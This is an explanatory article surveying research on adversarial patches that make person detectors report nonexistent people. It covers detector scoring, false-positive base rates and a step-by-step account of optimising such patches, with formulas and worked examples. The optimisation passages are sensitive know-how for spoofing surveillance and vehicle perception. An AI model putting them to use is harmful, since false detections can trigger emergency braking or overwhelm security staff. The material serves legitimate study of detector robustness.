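# Adversarial patches that make person detectors report people who are not there

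## What happens when a detector reports a person who is not there?

A person detector is a computer-vision model that takes an image and outputs boxes labelled "person", each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars use these models, most of which also detect other classes of object. An adversarial patch is a confined region of an image whose pixels someone has optimised to make a model err, with no limit on how visible the change is. When printed, it usually looks like a garish sticker or poster. Most research on patches and person detectors is about hiding the person who carries the patch, but a patch can also make a detector report a person where nobody is standing. Such a report is a false positive, which is a box that contains no object of the reported class.

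*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) presents a test set of 1,011 photographs of printed patches in public places. Twenty volunteers took the photographs with their phones, indoors and outdoors, in the summer of 2019. The team, at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, made sixty patches, one circular and one square for each combination of ten object classes and three detectors. Six of the patches were designed to make a detector report a person. When such a patch works, the detector draws a box around, for example, a ten-inch disc of blotchy colour propped on a bench with nobody near it, and labels it "person".

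Braunegg and colleagues pooled the ten classes in their success rates, so it is harder to say how often that happened. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) also printed posters, 60 centimetres square, meant to make a detector report a stop sign, a traffic light or a person. They published success rates only for the stop sign, but put videos of the other two online. An image in *IPatch* shows a patch causing the detector YOLOv3 to report a person in the middle of a road. So the effect exists, but much of the measured evidence about it comes from other classes of object.

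### From candidate boxes to a reported person

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLOv2, an earlier version of the same detector and the target of several patch experiments, processes an image. The model divides the image into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five candidate boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. For each candidate, it outputs a position and size, a probability for each of 80 classes, and a box confidence, which is its estimate of the probability that the box contains any object. Other authors call this confidence objectness. The model produces these outputs for every image, including a photograph of a bare wall. It has no separate output for an empty scene, which it represents by giving all 1,805 candidates low scores.

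A candidate box's score is its box confidence multiplied by the probability of its most likely class. A candidate with a box confidence of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5 for "person" therefore scores 0.1. The detector reports a box only if its score reaches the confidence threshold. Eykholt and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 in their YOLOv2 experiments, which is just low enough for this candidate to be reported. It would not be reported at the detector's default of 0.25. Braunegg and colleagues used 0.3, the standard value in the software library from which they took their models. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that one face detector reported faces so readily that they raised its threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. Scores from different models do not share a scale, so 0.8 on one is not necessarily stricter than 0.3 on another. On any given model,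 though, the same patch can produce a false person at one threshold and not at a higher one.

For a real pedestrian, a detector usually produces several candidate boxes above the threshold, each shifted slightly from the others. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes of the same class that overlap it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For example, if two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and one is 50 pixels to the right of the other, they share 10,000 pixels and together cover 30,000, so their IoU is one third. Non-maximum suppression does not remove a false person, because it always keeps the highest-scoring box in a cluster.

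One-stage detectors, such as SSD and the YOLO family, predict boxes and classes together in a single pass over the image. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object and then classify each region. *DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, gives the number of regions as about 20,000. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, learn to assign one prediction to each object, so they output their final boxes without non-maximum suppression.

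### What training on photographs leaves untested

These scores come from training on photographs in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. The most common collection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), which supplies the 80 classes mentioned above. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) note in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that COCO's annotators labelled even a hand on its own as "person". A detector trained on COCO therefore learns to report parts of people as well as whole figures.

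Training also teaches the model not to report background as objects. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual formula for the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let *p* be 1 if a candidate box contains an object and 0 if it does not, and let *q* be the model's estimate of *p*. The loss is −*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*). For an empty box, only the second term remains. It is zero when *q* is 0, about 0.7 when *q* is 0.5, and 4.6 when *q* is 0.99. Because confident false positives produce a large loss, the model learns over many thousands of photographs to avoid them on walls, foliage and parked cars.

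This pressure acts only on backgrounds that occur in the training photographs. A patch of 600 by 600 pixels, the size of most of the *APRICOT* designs, has more than a million adjustable colour values, and hardly any of the patterns they can form resemble anything people photograph. Developers then test the finished model on similar photographs, and Thys and colleagues point out that such a test set does not normally contain images designed to fool the model. A model can therefore score well on the test and still confidently report a person when shown a pattern unlike those in the photographs, and an attacker can search for such a pattern.

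A detector also learns from photographs where objects usually appear. Zhao and colleagues describe detectors as "remembering" an object's usual background, so a stop sign with a pole beneath it and a street behind it is easier to recognise and harder to hide. By the same reasoning, a detector might be more likely to report a false pedestrian on a pavement than on a ceiling, although that is an inference from stop signs.

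### Creating, hiding and mislabelling

Eykholt and colleagues gave the name "creation attack" to an attack that makes a detector report an absent object. Other papers call it an appearing, fabrication or false positive attack. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, and a mislabelling attack leaves the box on a real object but changes its class. *TOG* (2020) demonstrates all three against YOLOv3, using faint changes across the whole digital image instead of a patch. The changes make the detector miss objects, report a crowd of false ones, or label a stop sign an "umbrella".

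Mislabelling can also produce a false person, if the attack changes the label of an object the detector already finds, such as a fire hydrant, to "person". Creation instead adds a detection where the detector had found no object. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) says that earlier attacks aimed at a chosen label all relabelled objects the detector had already found, and presents adding new ones as its own contribution. The *APRICOT* patches (2019) seem to conflict with that claim, because they target chosen classes in an arbitrary scene, unless the patch itself counts as the relabelled object.

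An attack is a targeted success if the detector reports the class the attacker intended, and an untargeted success if it reports any class. If a patch is meant to be detected as a person but the detector reports a kite, the attack is only an untargeted success, which does not help an attacker who wants false person detections.

The KU Leuven patch of 2019 was designed for a different problem, hiding a person who is there. Thys and colleagues optimised a square of about 40 by 40 centimetres for a person to hold in front of the body so that YOLOv2 would miss them. They pasted it digitally onto pedestrians in the Inria collection of photographs and measured recall, the share of people whom the detector still found, at a threshold of 0.4. Recall without a patch was 100% because they had taken the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the truth. As a control, they used a square of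 random noise of the same size in the same position, which shows how much the detector errs merely because something covers part of the body. The control lowered recall to 87.14%, and the best optimised patch lowered it to 26.46%. Thys and colleagues also reported that printed copies worked "quite well" on video if the person held them in the right place, but they showed examples and gave no count.

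Later hiding experiments are similar. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a camera in a car approached a standing pedestrian from 20 metres away. The detector reported the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them when the sheet carried the patch. Hiding dominates the field so much that *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's aim against a person detector as going undetected or passing for something other than a human, which leaves out making the detector report people who are not there.

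### Why one box is enough

The two attacks place opposite demands on the candidate boxes. A person in front of the camera typically raises the scores of many boxes at once, and the hiding attack fails if even one stays above the threshold, because the detector then reports the person. The attacker must therefore keep lowering the highest score on the body until every box is below the threshold. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) attacks the box positions and non-maximum suppression along with the confidence scores.

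A creation attack needs only one candidate to score above the threshold, and newer detectors give it more chances. YOLOv3 makes predictions on three grids, for large, medium and small objects, and a box from any one of them is enough for it to report a person. Zhao and colleagues exploited this by aiming their posters only at the grid for small objects, which relies on few pixels and is the easiest to fool. A hiding patch, by contrast, fails if any grid still detects the person.

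Creating a false detection is not easier than hiding a person, because the patch has to do more. The detection score is the product of objectness and a class score, so a hiding patch can succeed by lowering either one, and the best KU Leuven patch lowered only the objectness. A creation patch has to raise both, so Eykholt and colleagues optimised theirs to raise the box confidence to 0.2 first and then worked on the class. It also has to supply nearly all of the evidence itself, whereas a hiding patch spoils evidence that is already in the image.

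The early results, all for stop signs, are also mixed. On indoor video, the hiding poster of Eykholt and colleagues made YOLOv2 miss a real sign in 85.6% of frames. Their creation stickers, placed on a cupboard and an office wall within ten feet of the camera, made it report false signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They had spent much less time on the creation attack and call the result preliminary, so the difference in effort may explain the gap more than any difference in difficulty.

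Creation and hiding attacks differ more clearly in how distance affects them. Zhao and colleagues found that their creation posters worked best close up and head-on, succeeding in over 98% of frames at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day, and worked less well further away. Their hiding stickers worked better with distance, with success rising from 70% of frames at 10 to 15 metres to 89% at 20 to 25 metres. Distance blurs detail, which makes a real sign harder to detect even without an attack and also blurs the features that a false sign depends on.

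### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and learned weights, and can compute how a change to any pixel would change the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks these and can at most submit images and read the boxes that come back. Many black-box attackers instead optimise a patch against a model of their own, without querying the target, and rely on transfer, the success of a patch on a model it was not optimised against. Surveys use "grey-box" inconsistently. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues mean an attacker with partial knowledge, while Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, mean transfer.

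Patches often fail to transfer between detectors. The KU Leuven hiding patches worked poorly on Faster R-CNN, whose architecture has little in common with YOLOv2's. One of them resembled a teddy bear, which is a COCO class, and Thys and colleagues expected such a patch to be less effective on models whose training data contain no teddy bears.

A digital attack changes the pixels of an image file before the detector receives it. A physical attack changes only the scene, so a printed pattern must still work despite the effects of the printer, the light, the angle and the lens. Many patch experiments fall between the two, because the researchers paste a patch into photographs, which tests the pattern but skips the printing and the camera. An attack that works digitally may work less well physically. Lu and colleagues designed three altered stop signs that all reliably fooled Faster R-CNN when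 inserted digitally into video. When they printed the signs and drove past them, two fooled it only occasionally, and the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, fooled it more often.

### Who would want false people

A burglar might want a surveillance system to raise so many false alarms that the guards stop answering them. Eykholt and colleagues compare a similar use of false stop signs to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a computer system with bogus requests. Many false boxes can also slow the detector, because non-maximum suppression has to compare them all. Other attackers might want to stop a vehicle. Braunegg and colleagues imagine a patch on the road that a self-driving car mistakes for another car, so that it brakes or swerves. A false pedestrian would have the same effect. They add that a bystander would see only a coloured patch and would not understand why the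 car was behaving erratically. An attacker who wants to discredit the system would be aiming for that confusion.

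## How often do ordinary pictures without people set off person detectors?

Person detectors sometimes report people in scenes that contain neither a person nor an attack. The rate at which a detector does this is its base rate, and an attack's effect is the increase over that rate. For example, if a detector reports a person in 10% of photographs of a patch on a wall and 6% of photographs of a blank sheet in the same place, the patch accounts for only four of the ten percentage points.

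A detector's false alarm rate on pictures without people depends on its confidence threshold and on the scene. Lowering the threshold raises the rate, and a wooded street may produce more false alarms than an empty corridor. Some researchers count false boxes per image, while others report the share of images or crops with at least one false box. The acceptable rate depends on what the system is used for. Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018), in *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, write that it is acceptable for a driver-assistance system to miss about one person in ten, as long as its false alarm rate is essentially zero.

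### False pedestrians in street scenes

Zhang, Benenson and colleagues (2016), in *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, sorted a detector's false positives by hand. They ran Checkerboards, one of the best pedestrian detectors of the time, on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark's test set, 4,024 frames of video filmed from a car in Los Angeles. They chose a threshold that would give one false positive for every ten frames, and examined all 402. At 30 frames a second, that rate would mean three false positives every second, although a single lamp post might account for many in a row.

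Most of the 402 false positives were boxes on background that touched no real person. The usual causes were vertical structures, tree leaves and traffic lights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector needs to use more of the image above and below a candidate box, so that it can estimate the object's height and detect structures that continue beyond the box. The other false positives were either badly placed boxes on real people, mainly second boxes on someone already detected, or the result of errors in the benchmark's labels. Only the background errors are relevant to a creation attack, which makes the detector report a person where nobody is standing.

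The mix of errors changes with the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated a detector's results without the badly placed boxes, the results improved at strict thresholds, whereas removing the background errors helped at looser ones. *Taking a Deeper Look at Pedestrians* (2015) reports a similar pattern for neural networks on the same benchmark. The highest-scoring false positives looked like badly placed boxes, but almost all the errors that worsened the overall result were background detected as pedestrians. If newer detectors behave the same way, raising the threshold reduces false detections in scenes without people faster than it reduces false positives overall.

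Zhang and colleagues asked experts to mark the pedestrians in the same street scenes, shown one frame at a time and in random order so that motion could not help. When set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best detectors made ten times as many errors as the experts, so the scenes were not especially ambiguous to people. However, Checkerboards is a decision forest that uses hand-designed features, so we can infer little from its error rate about a current neural network.

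Some of the labels are also wrong. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) re-examined the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used collection of driving scenes, and found 85 boxes that contained no pedestrian. If a detector reports a person in one of these boxes, the benchmark counts the false detection as correct.

### Posters, statues and paintings

A traffic light has roughly the proportions of a standing person, but a statue or a life-size advertisement depicts one, which is a different problem for a detector. Detectors are trained on photographs of people, and a poster of a person reproduces most of that appearance. A detection on the poster is still a false positive for a burglar alarm, which has to establish whether somebody is there, even though the detector has correctly recognised the image of a person. The same is true of a picture of a pedestrian projected onto a road.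 Adversarial patches should also be compared with such depictions, because an attacker who can get the same false detection from an ordinary poster does not need to optimise a patch.

Pedestrian benchmarks tend not to penalise detectors for reporting depictions of people. When Zhang and colleagues relabelled the Caltech images, they told their annotators to mark "ignore" regions over crowds and over human shapes that are not people, such as posters and statues. The scoring disregards detections in those regions, so a detector could report every statue as a person without lowering its score. A good score is therefore no evidence that the detector would rarely report people who are not there in a sculpture park or a clothes shop full of mannequins. The original labels lacked many of the ignore regions, and this was the main kind of labelling error Zhang and colleagues found among the 402 false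 positives.

An early experiment with paintings gives some idea of how readily detectors respond to depictions of people. In *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014) tested four person detectors, all trained only on photographs, on 218 Picasso paintings whose titles indicate that they show people. Cubist painters broke figures into fragments and rearranged them. Eighteen volunteers drew boxes around the figures, and the median of their boxes served as the correct answer. Ginosar and colleagues therefore counted a box on a painted woman as a success, although it would be a false alarm in a security system.

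They measured average precision, which combines recall with precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1. The deformable parts model (DPM), which looks for body parts in a flexible arrangement, did best of the four. It scored 0.38 on the paintings, close to its 0.41 on ordinary photographs. R-CNN, the only neural network in the test and an ancestor of Faster R-CNN, did worse on the paintings, and Ginosar and colleagues suspect that it had adapted too closely to photographs. The volunteers and all four detectors became less accurate as the paintings became more abstract.

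The comparison with photographs makes the detectors look better than they were. Picasso's figures fill most of the canvas, so even a random large box often overlaps one well enough to count, and many of the photographs had no people in them. The result still shows that a person detector can respond to a figure whose parts are in the wrong places. But all four detectors are now obsolete, and their scores don't indicate how often a current model would report a painted person.

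### What cherries have in common with a person

Some false positives look nothing like people. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) found that DPM had reported a person in a picture of cherries and a car in a patch of sea. DPM first converts the image into a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records how strongly the edges in each small cell run in each direction and discards colour and fine detail. Many different images have almost the same HOG features, so the detector cannot tell them apart.

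Vondrick and colleagues wanted to turn the features of false detections back into pictures that people could inspect. Given the features *y*, they looked for a natural image *x* that minimizes the squared difference between its HOG features φ(*x*) and *y*. Searching for this image directly gave poor results, so they used about a million training samples to learn two matched dictionaries of roughly a thousand entries each, one of image fragments and one of the corresponding HOG features. Their program expresses *y* as a weighted sum of HOG entries, then adds up the matching fragments with the same weights to reconstruct the picture.

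The reconstructions of the high-scoring false positives looked like people, chairs and cars, though the original photographs showed none of these. Vondrick and colleagues concluded that the features caused the errors, and that more training data or a better learning algorithm was unlikely to remove them.

To test this, Vondrick and colleagues showed online workers images reconstructed from the HOG features that DPM uses, and asked whether each showed the object. The images came from about 5,000 windows per category that DPM had scored highly, around a fifth of which were correct detections. With 25 judgements averaged per window, the workers' average precision on chairs was 0.63, against 0.51 for DPM. It rose to 0.96 when they saw the original photographs, so HOG had discarded most of the information they needed. On people, the workers did worse than DPM, scoring 0.69 against 0.79. Vondrick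 and colleagues attribute this to humans being good at "fabricating people in abstract drawings".

Current detectors learn their features from data, so the argument against HOG does not apply to them directly. Some evidence suggests that, for faces, a learned detector's false positives also share features with real examples. Natsume, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Fake Faces*, collected 77,885 false positives from a neural face detector and trained a second network to distinguish them from other objects, without showing it any real faces. When they tested this network on real faces mixed with other objects, it found 99.9% of the faces, and 98.7% of the images it classified as faces were faces. Most of the false positives it had learned from did not look like faces to people.

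This evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The "other objects" were images in which the face detector had found no face, and the real faces in the test were ones it had cropped. A network that had only learned to imitate the detector would therefore have scored just as well. Natsume and colleagues also used an automatic filter to remove real faces from the training images, and it may have missed some. But if errors do share features with real examples, an attacker may not need an image that looks human, and some optimised images that trigger detectors do not.

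### Faces in wood grain and electrical sockets

Pareidolia is the human tendency to see a face or figure in something that contains none, such as a cloud or the front of a car. If person detectors had the same tendency, face-like objects would be an obvious source of false detections.

In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) tested a face detector on photographs of things that look like faces. They built a set of about 5,000 photographs, FacesInThings, by searching a large collection of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces". They removed pictures containing real human or animal faces and drew a box around each illusory face. They then ran two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector, and counted the illusory faces as the correct answers. The average precision was 7.9% for one version and 2.8% for the other.

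The gap between people and the detector comes partly from the training data. Further training on illusory faces raised the two figures to 33.9% and 27.1%. Training on animal faces instead raised them to 16.7% and 15.4%. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that people may see faces in objects partly because our ancestors had to notice animals as well as each other.

They also asked which random patterns are most likely to look like a face. In a simple model, a face needs four features (two eyes, a nose and a mouth), each occurring exactly once in its own region and in none of the other three. If each feature occurs at random λ times per region on average, the probability of a face is λ⁴e^(−16λ). This is greatest at λ = 1/4, when each region holds one feature on average. Plainer images are more likely to lack a feature, and busier ones are more likely to have extra features in the wrong places.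 Hamilton and colleagues found that people shown random noise reported the most faces at an intermediate level of detail, as did the detectors that had been given further training. This may matter for patch experiments that use random noise as a control, as the KU Leuven experiment did, because a detector's error rate on noise could depend on how fine the noise is. That is an inference from faces, and none of these experiments tested it on a person detector.

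Older face detectors were even less sensitive to face-like objects. Natsume and colleagues tested detectors on 1,313 images of face-like objects and the same number of ordinary scenes without faces. The Viola-Jones detector, a hand-designed method from 2001, reported a face in 1.06% of the face-like objects and 0.84% of the ordinary scenes, a difference of about three images. A neural detector reported a face in 7.09% and 1.83%, so face-like objects did raise its error rate. Both detectors found about 87% of real faces.

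Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, extended the test to a person detector. They cropped 4,522 FacesInThings photographs to the illusory face with a small margin, and ran RetinaFace and the smallest version of YOLOv8 on the crops. RetinaFace reported a face in 51 crops (1.1%), and YOLOv8 reported a person in 8.6%. The 8.6% rate alone does not establish that YOLOv8 mistook the illusory faces for people.

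A control suggests that the face-like arrangement does not explain why YOLOv8 reported people in these pictures. For 400 of the photographs, Chen and colleagues also cut out a square of background away from any illusory face. YOLOv8 reported a person in 25 of the 400 face-like regions (6.25%) and in 26 of the 400 background squares (6.5%). Its errors were also no rarer on faces that people had found hard to spot than on easy ones, whereas RetinaFace's error rate fell from 1.5% on the easy faces to 0.2% on the hard ones.

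This result applies only to illusory faces that people had seen as non-human, such as an animal or a cartoon character, because all 400 photographs were of that kind. Across the full set, YOLOv8 reported a person in 12.4% of the regions that people had seen as human-like and 7.3% of the rest. Chen and colleagues had no background squares to compare with the human-like regions, so a human-looking face may still raise the error rate. With 400 crops of each kind, the comparison could also have missed a difference of about three percentage points in either direction.

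The 6.5% rate also can't be assumed to hold for a street camera, because the squares are small cut-outs without their surroundings, and a few may contain real people. Hamilton and colleagues had removed photographs with real faces, but that would not necessarily exclude a hand or a person seen from behind. Chen and colleagues checked the squares only with the two detectors.

### Models that answer in words

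Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in six models that are not detectors. Three of them, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, are vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and produce a written answer. Two are versions of CLIP, which compares an image with several short texts and returns the closest match. The sixth, a vision transformer (ViT), takes only images and assigns each crop to the category whose examples it most resembles. All six had to label each crop as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. For the five that use text, the prompt or the matching texts described "human" as "a human face".

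Besides the background squares, they used two other controls. In one, they cut the face-like region into an 8 by 8 grid and shuffled the tiles, which keeps the colours and textures but destroys the face. In the other, they replaced the region with a plain patch of its average colour. The table gives the percentage of the 400 crops of each kind that each model labelled human, with the two detectors for comparison. Chen and colleagues report detector results only for the regions and the backgrounds.

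| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (reports a person) | 6.25 | 6.5 | – | – |
| RetinaFace (reports a face) | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| CLIP, smaller version | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| CLIP, larger version | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
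| ViT | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL labelled similar shares of the face-like regions human, but only LLaVA-1.5 was responding to the face. Its rate of "human" labels fell as the face disappeared, and reached zero on plain colour. Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every plain patch. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of these patches without giving it the five categories, it described a person in all 20, typically someone standing in a room with a white wall. It gave the same description when they supplied no image, so the person came from the model's learned language patterns. LLaVA-1.5 described the plain patches as walls, and SmolVLM described them as solid colours.

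CLIP labelled shuffled tiles human far more often than intact illusory faces. It always returns the closest of the texts it is given, and "none of the above" is a poor match for any picture. When Chen and colleagues gave it four texts per category, including concrete ones such as "household objects without a face", the share of shuffled tiles that the smaller version labelled human fell from 86% to 22%, and the share of plain patches fell to zero. An object detector can reject such pictures more easily, because it can report no objects.

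The wording of the question mattered as much for LLaVA-1.5. Given only the five category names and no descriptions, it labelled 11% of the face-like regions human, compared with 16.8% of the background squares. When the prompt mentioned that the crop might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, it labelled 96% of the regions and all the plain patches human. The three vision-language models are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so these rates do not describe current systems. Anyone who uses such a model to check for people still needs a base rate for the exact question they will ask. Chen and colleagues recommend including an input with no structure, which in a patch experiment would be a sheet of plain colour hung where the patch will go.

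## How is a patch made that a detector reports as a person?

An attacker makes a patch that a detector reports as a person by reversing the detector's training procedure. Developers train a detector by adjusting its weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss on a fixed set of photographs. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce a different loss, one that falls as the person score at the patch rises. *TOG* describes its own whole-image attacks as reversed training, and the description also applies to patches.

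### The optimisation loop

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) describes how to make a patch that a detector reports as a stop sign, and the same steps would work for a person. The program starts with a plain grey square or a chosen picture and pastes it into a street scene at a random size, position and angle. It runs the detector on the scene and computes the loss, which measures the difference between the output and the detection the attacker wants, a box at the patch with the chosen label and the highest possible confidence. The program then computes the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each pixel value, and shifts every patch pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It doesn't change the detector or the rest of the scene. The program repeats these steps many times with new scenes and positions.

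Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues used 1,213 images from a driving simulator to optimise their patch and another 304 to test it. They copied the camera settings of a standard dataset for the driving system they wanted to fool, so that the scenes would resemble the system's usual input.

For a single candidate box, the simplest suitable loss is −log *s*, where *s* is the box's person score. This loss falls from 3.9 at a score of 0.02 to 0.5 at 0.62 and zero at 1. Published attacks usually add terms. The stop-sign patch, for example, had separate terms for the box's class, confidence and location.

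Large steps along the gradient can stall the optimisation, as Lu and colleagues found when they altered stop signs to hide them from Faster R-CNN. They suggest that training makes the network's output nearly constant over large regions of possible images, so the gradient fluctuates from place to place and is a poor guide to what happens further away. They therefore took hundreds or thousands of small steps, each using only the sign of the gradient to change each colour value by the smallest amount an image file can record.

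For a creation patch *p*, an update of this kind is

*p* ← clip( *p* − α · sign(∇ₚ*L*) )

where ∇ₚ*L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch pixels and α is the step size. The clip operation moves any value that has left the valid colour range back to the nearest limit.

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the *DPatch* attack omitted the clipping, so its patches contained colours that no image can hold. They measured each attack's effect by mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over all the classes a detector can report. Their version of DPatch lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 9.2% without clipping, but only to 39.6% with it. In the test with clipping, they also varied the patch's position, size, angle and brightness, so clipping may not explain the whole difference.

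Lee and Kolter thought DPatch did so little harm after they clipped it because its loss rewards the detector for drawing a box at the patch but barely penalizes it for still finding other objects. The detector often reported the patch with high confidence and went on reporting everything else. This didn't meet their goal of suppressing the other objects, but it would be enough for a creation attack.

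### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how small changes to many pixel values can add up to a false detection. Suppose a detector assigns a person logit of −4 to a candidate box on a bare wall. A logit is the raw output *z* that the network converts into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), so the score is about 0.02. The attacker pastes a grey patch of 50 by 50 pixels into the box. Each pixel has three colour values, so the patch has 7,500 values, which start near 0 and can range from −1 to 1.

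Suppose also that the gradient of the logit has a mean absolute value of 0.001. Moving a single pixel value from 0 to 1 would then typically change the logit by only 0.001. But if the attacker changes every value by 0.6 in the direction that raises the logit, the logit rises by 7,500 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 4.5. This brings the logit to 0.5 and the score to 0.62, so the detector reports a person at a threshold of 0.3.

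The example also shows why such patches are so visible. The *TOG* attacks limit each change to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.062 on the scale used here. With changes that small, the same 7,500 values would add less than 0.5 to the logit and the score would be only 0.03, so a faint attack has to change far more of the image.

Suppose the camera moves, and the new angle and distance leave only 40% of the patch's effect. The patch now adds 1.8 to the logit instead of 4.5, which makes the logit −2.2 and the score 0.10. This is below the threshold of 0.3, so the detector reports nothing.

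In a real detector, the gradient changes as the patch changes, so the program has to recompute it after every step. The total effect of the pixel changes may be larger or smaller than the sum calculated from the first gradient.

### Averaging over many views

Expectation over transformation addresses the problem of the moving camera. The attacker optimises the patch for its average effect over many simulated views instead of its effect in one. Braunegg and colleagues give the formula for their *APRICOT* patches, which in slightly simplified notation is

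*p̂* = arg minₚ 𝔼ₓ,ₜ [ *L*( *f*( *t*(*x*, *p*) ), *y*′ ) ]

Here *p* is any candidate patch and *p̂* is the finished one. *x* is a random background photograph from a collection *X*, and *t* is a random transformation from a set *T*, such as rotating the patch by 30 degrees and shrinking it to a tenth of the image. *t*(*x*, *p*) is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in, *f* is the detector with its weights frozen, and *y*′ is the class the attacker wants, such as "person". *L* is the loss, which is low when the detector reports *y*′ at the patch. 𝔼 is the average over all backgrounds and transformations, and "arg min" means the patch for which that average is lowest. The program estimates the average from random samples because it can't be computed over every possible view.

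Suppose the invented example now has two views, front and side. The first patch adds 4.5 to the logit from the front but only 1.8 from the side, so its average loss is (0.47 + 2.31)/2 = 1.39. A second patch that adds 3.6 in both views scores 0.40 in each and has an average loss of 0.91. Expectation over transformation therefore favours the second patch, which is weaker from the front but exceeds the threshold of 0.3 in both views.

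A patch can be expected to work only under the conditions its maker simulated. In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) altered stop signs so that Faster R-CNN would report something else, but they did not simulate oblique viewing angles. All three of their strongest designs failed when viewed from 60 degrees, and the detector reported a stop sign. Lee and Kolter simulated tilts of up to 5 degrees, rotations of up to 10 degrees, and brightness from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original.

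A patch is harder to find when it must work across many views. Lu and colleagues could hide a stop sign in a single photograph with a tiny change, but a pattern that worked across many views had to alter the sign conspicuously. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) warn in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* that a patch may improve on average over simulated views and still fail in the plain camera image, so they count successes only on the plain image. Their experiments tested patches that hide objects. Adding simulated views barely changed the success rate against YOLOv5 (79.3% compared with 77.5%) but raised the median number of queries to the detector from 1,079 to 1,582.

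### From a relabelled stop sign to *APRICOT*

The *APRICOT* patches are based directly on ShapeShifter, in which Chen and colleagues tried to make Faster R-CNN report a stop sign as a person or a sports ball while people still recognised it as a stop sign. They let the program change only the red part of the sign, not the white lettering. The first part of their loss fell as the detector became more confident in the target class. The second was the squared difference between the altered sign and a real one, multiplied by a constant *c*, so a smaller *c* allowed a stronger and more conspicuous pattern. They kept pixel values between −1 and 1 by writing each as the hyperbolic tangent of an unrestricted number, rather than by clipping.

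They printed the signs and photographed them indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle. "Person" was the top label in 13 of the 15 photographs (87%) with *c* at 0.005, but in only two (13%) with *c* at 0.01. The difference may not be entirely due to *c*, because they printed the stronger designs on a photo printer and the weaker ones on a different machine.

Chen and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.3 instead of the software's default of 0.5, and described this as a stricter test of the attack. That is true when the attacker wants the sign to go undetected, but a lower threshold makes it easier to get the detector to report a person. Only nine of the 13 "person" detections scored at least 0.5.

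They also filmed the strongest "person" sign from a car approaching slowly from about 200 feet away. The detector reported a person in 190 of the 405 frames (47%), a stop sign in one, and nothing at the sign in the other 214. They then ran seven other detectors on the 15 indoor photographs. One still found the stop sign in all 15, and another found it in only one.

These are mislabelling results, because the sign is a real object. Chen and colleagues suggested that an attacker could drop the limits on shape and colour and attach the pattern to something else, such as a street light or a rubbish bin. Braunegg and colleagues did much the same for *APRICOT*, modifying the ShapeShifter code to remove the stop-sign outline and the colour restriction. They pasted each patch into random photographs from COCO, at any rotation and at 5 to 50% of the size of the image.

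*APRICOT* optimised each patch for 500 iterations with Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the step size for each pixel value. The patches targeted three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. ShapeShifter had been built for a two-stage model, so the code had to be adapted for the last two. The SSD patches were only 256 pixels square. Lee and Kolter ran 300,000 iterations for their hiding patch and kept the best of five attempts. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since an iteration can use one photograph or many, but the *APRICOT* patches may not be the strongest that this method can produce.

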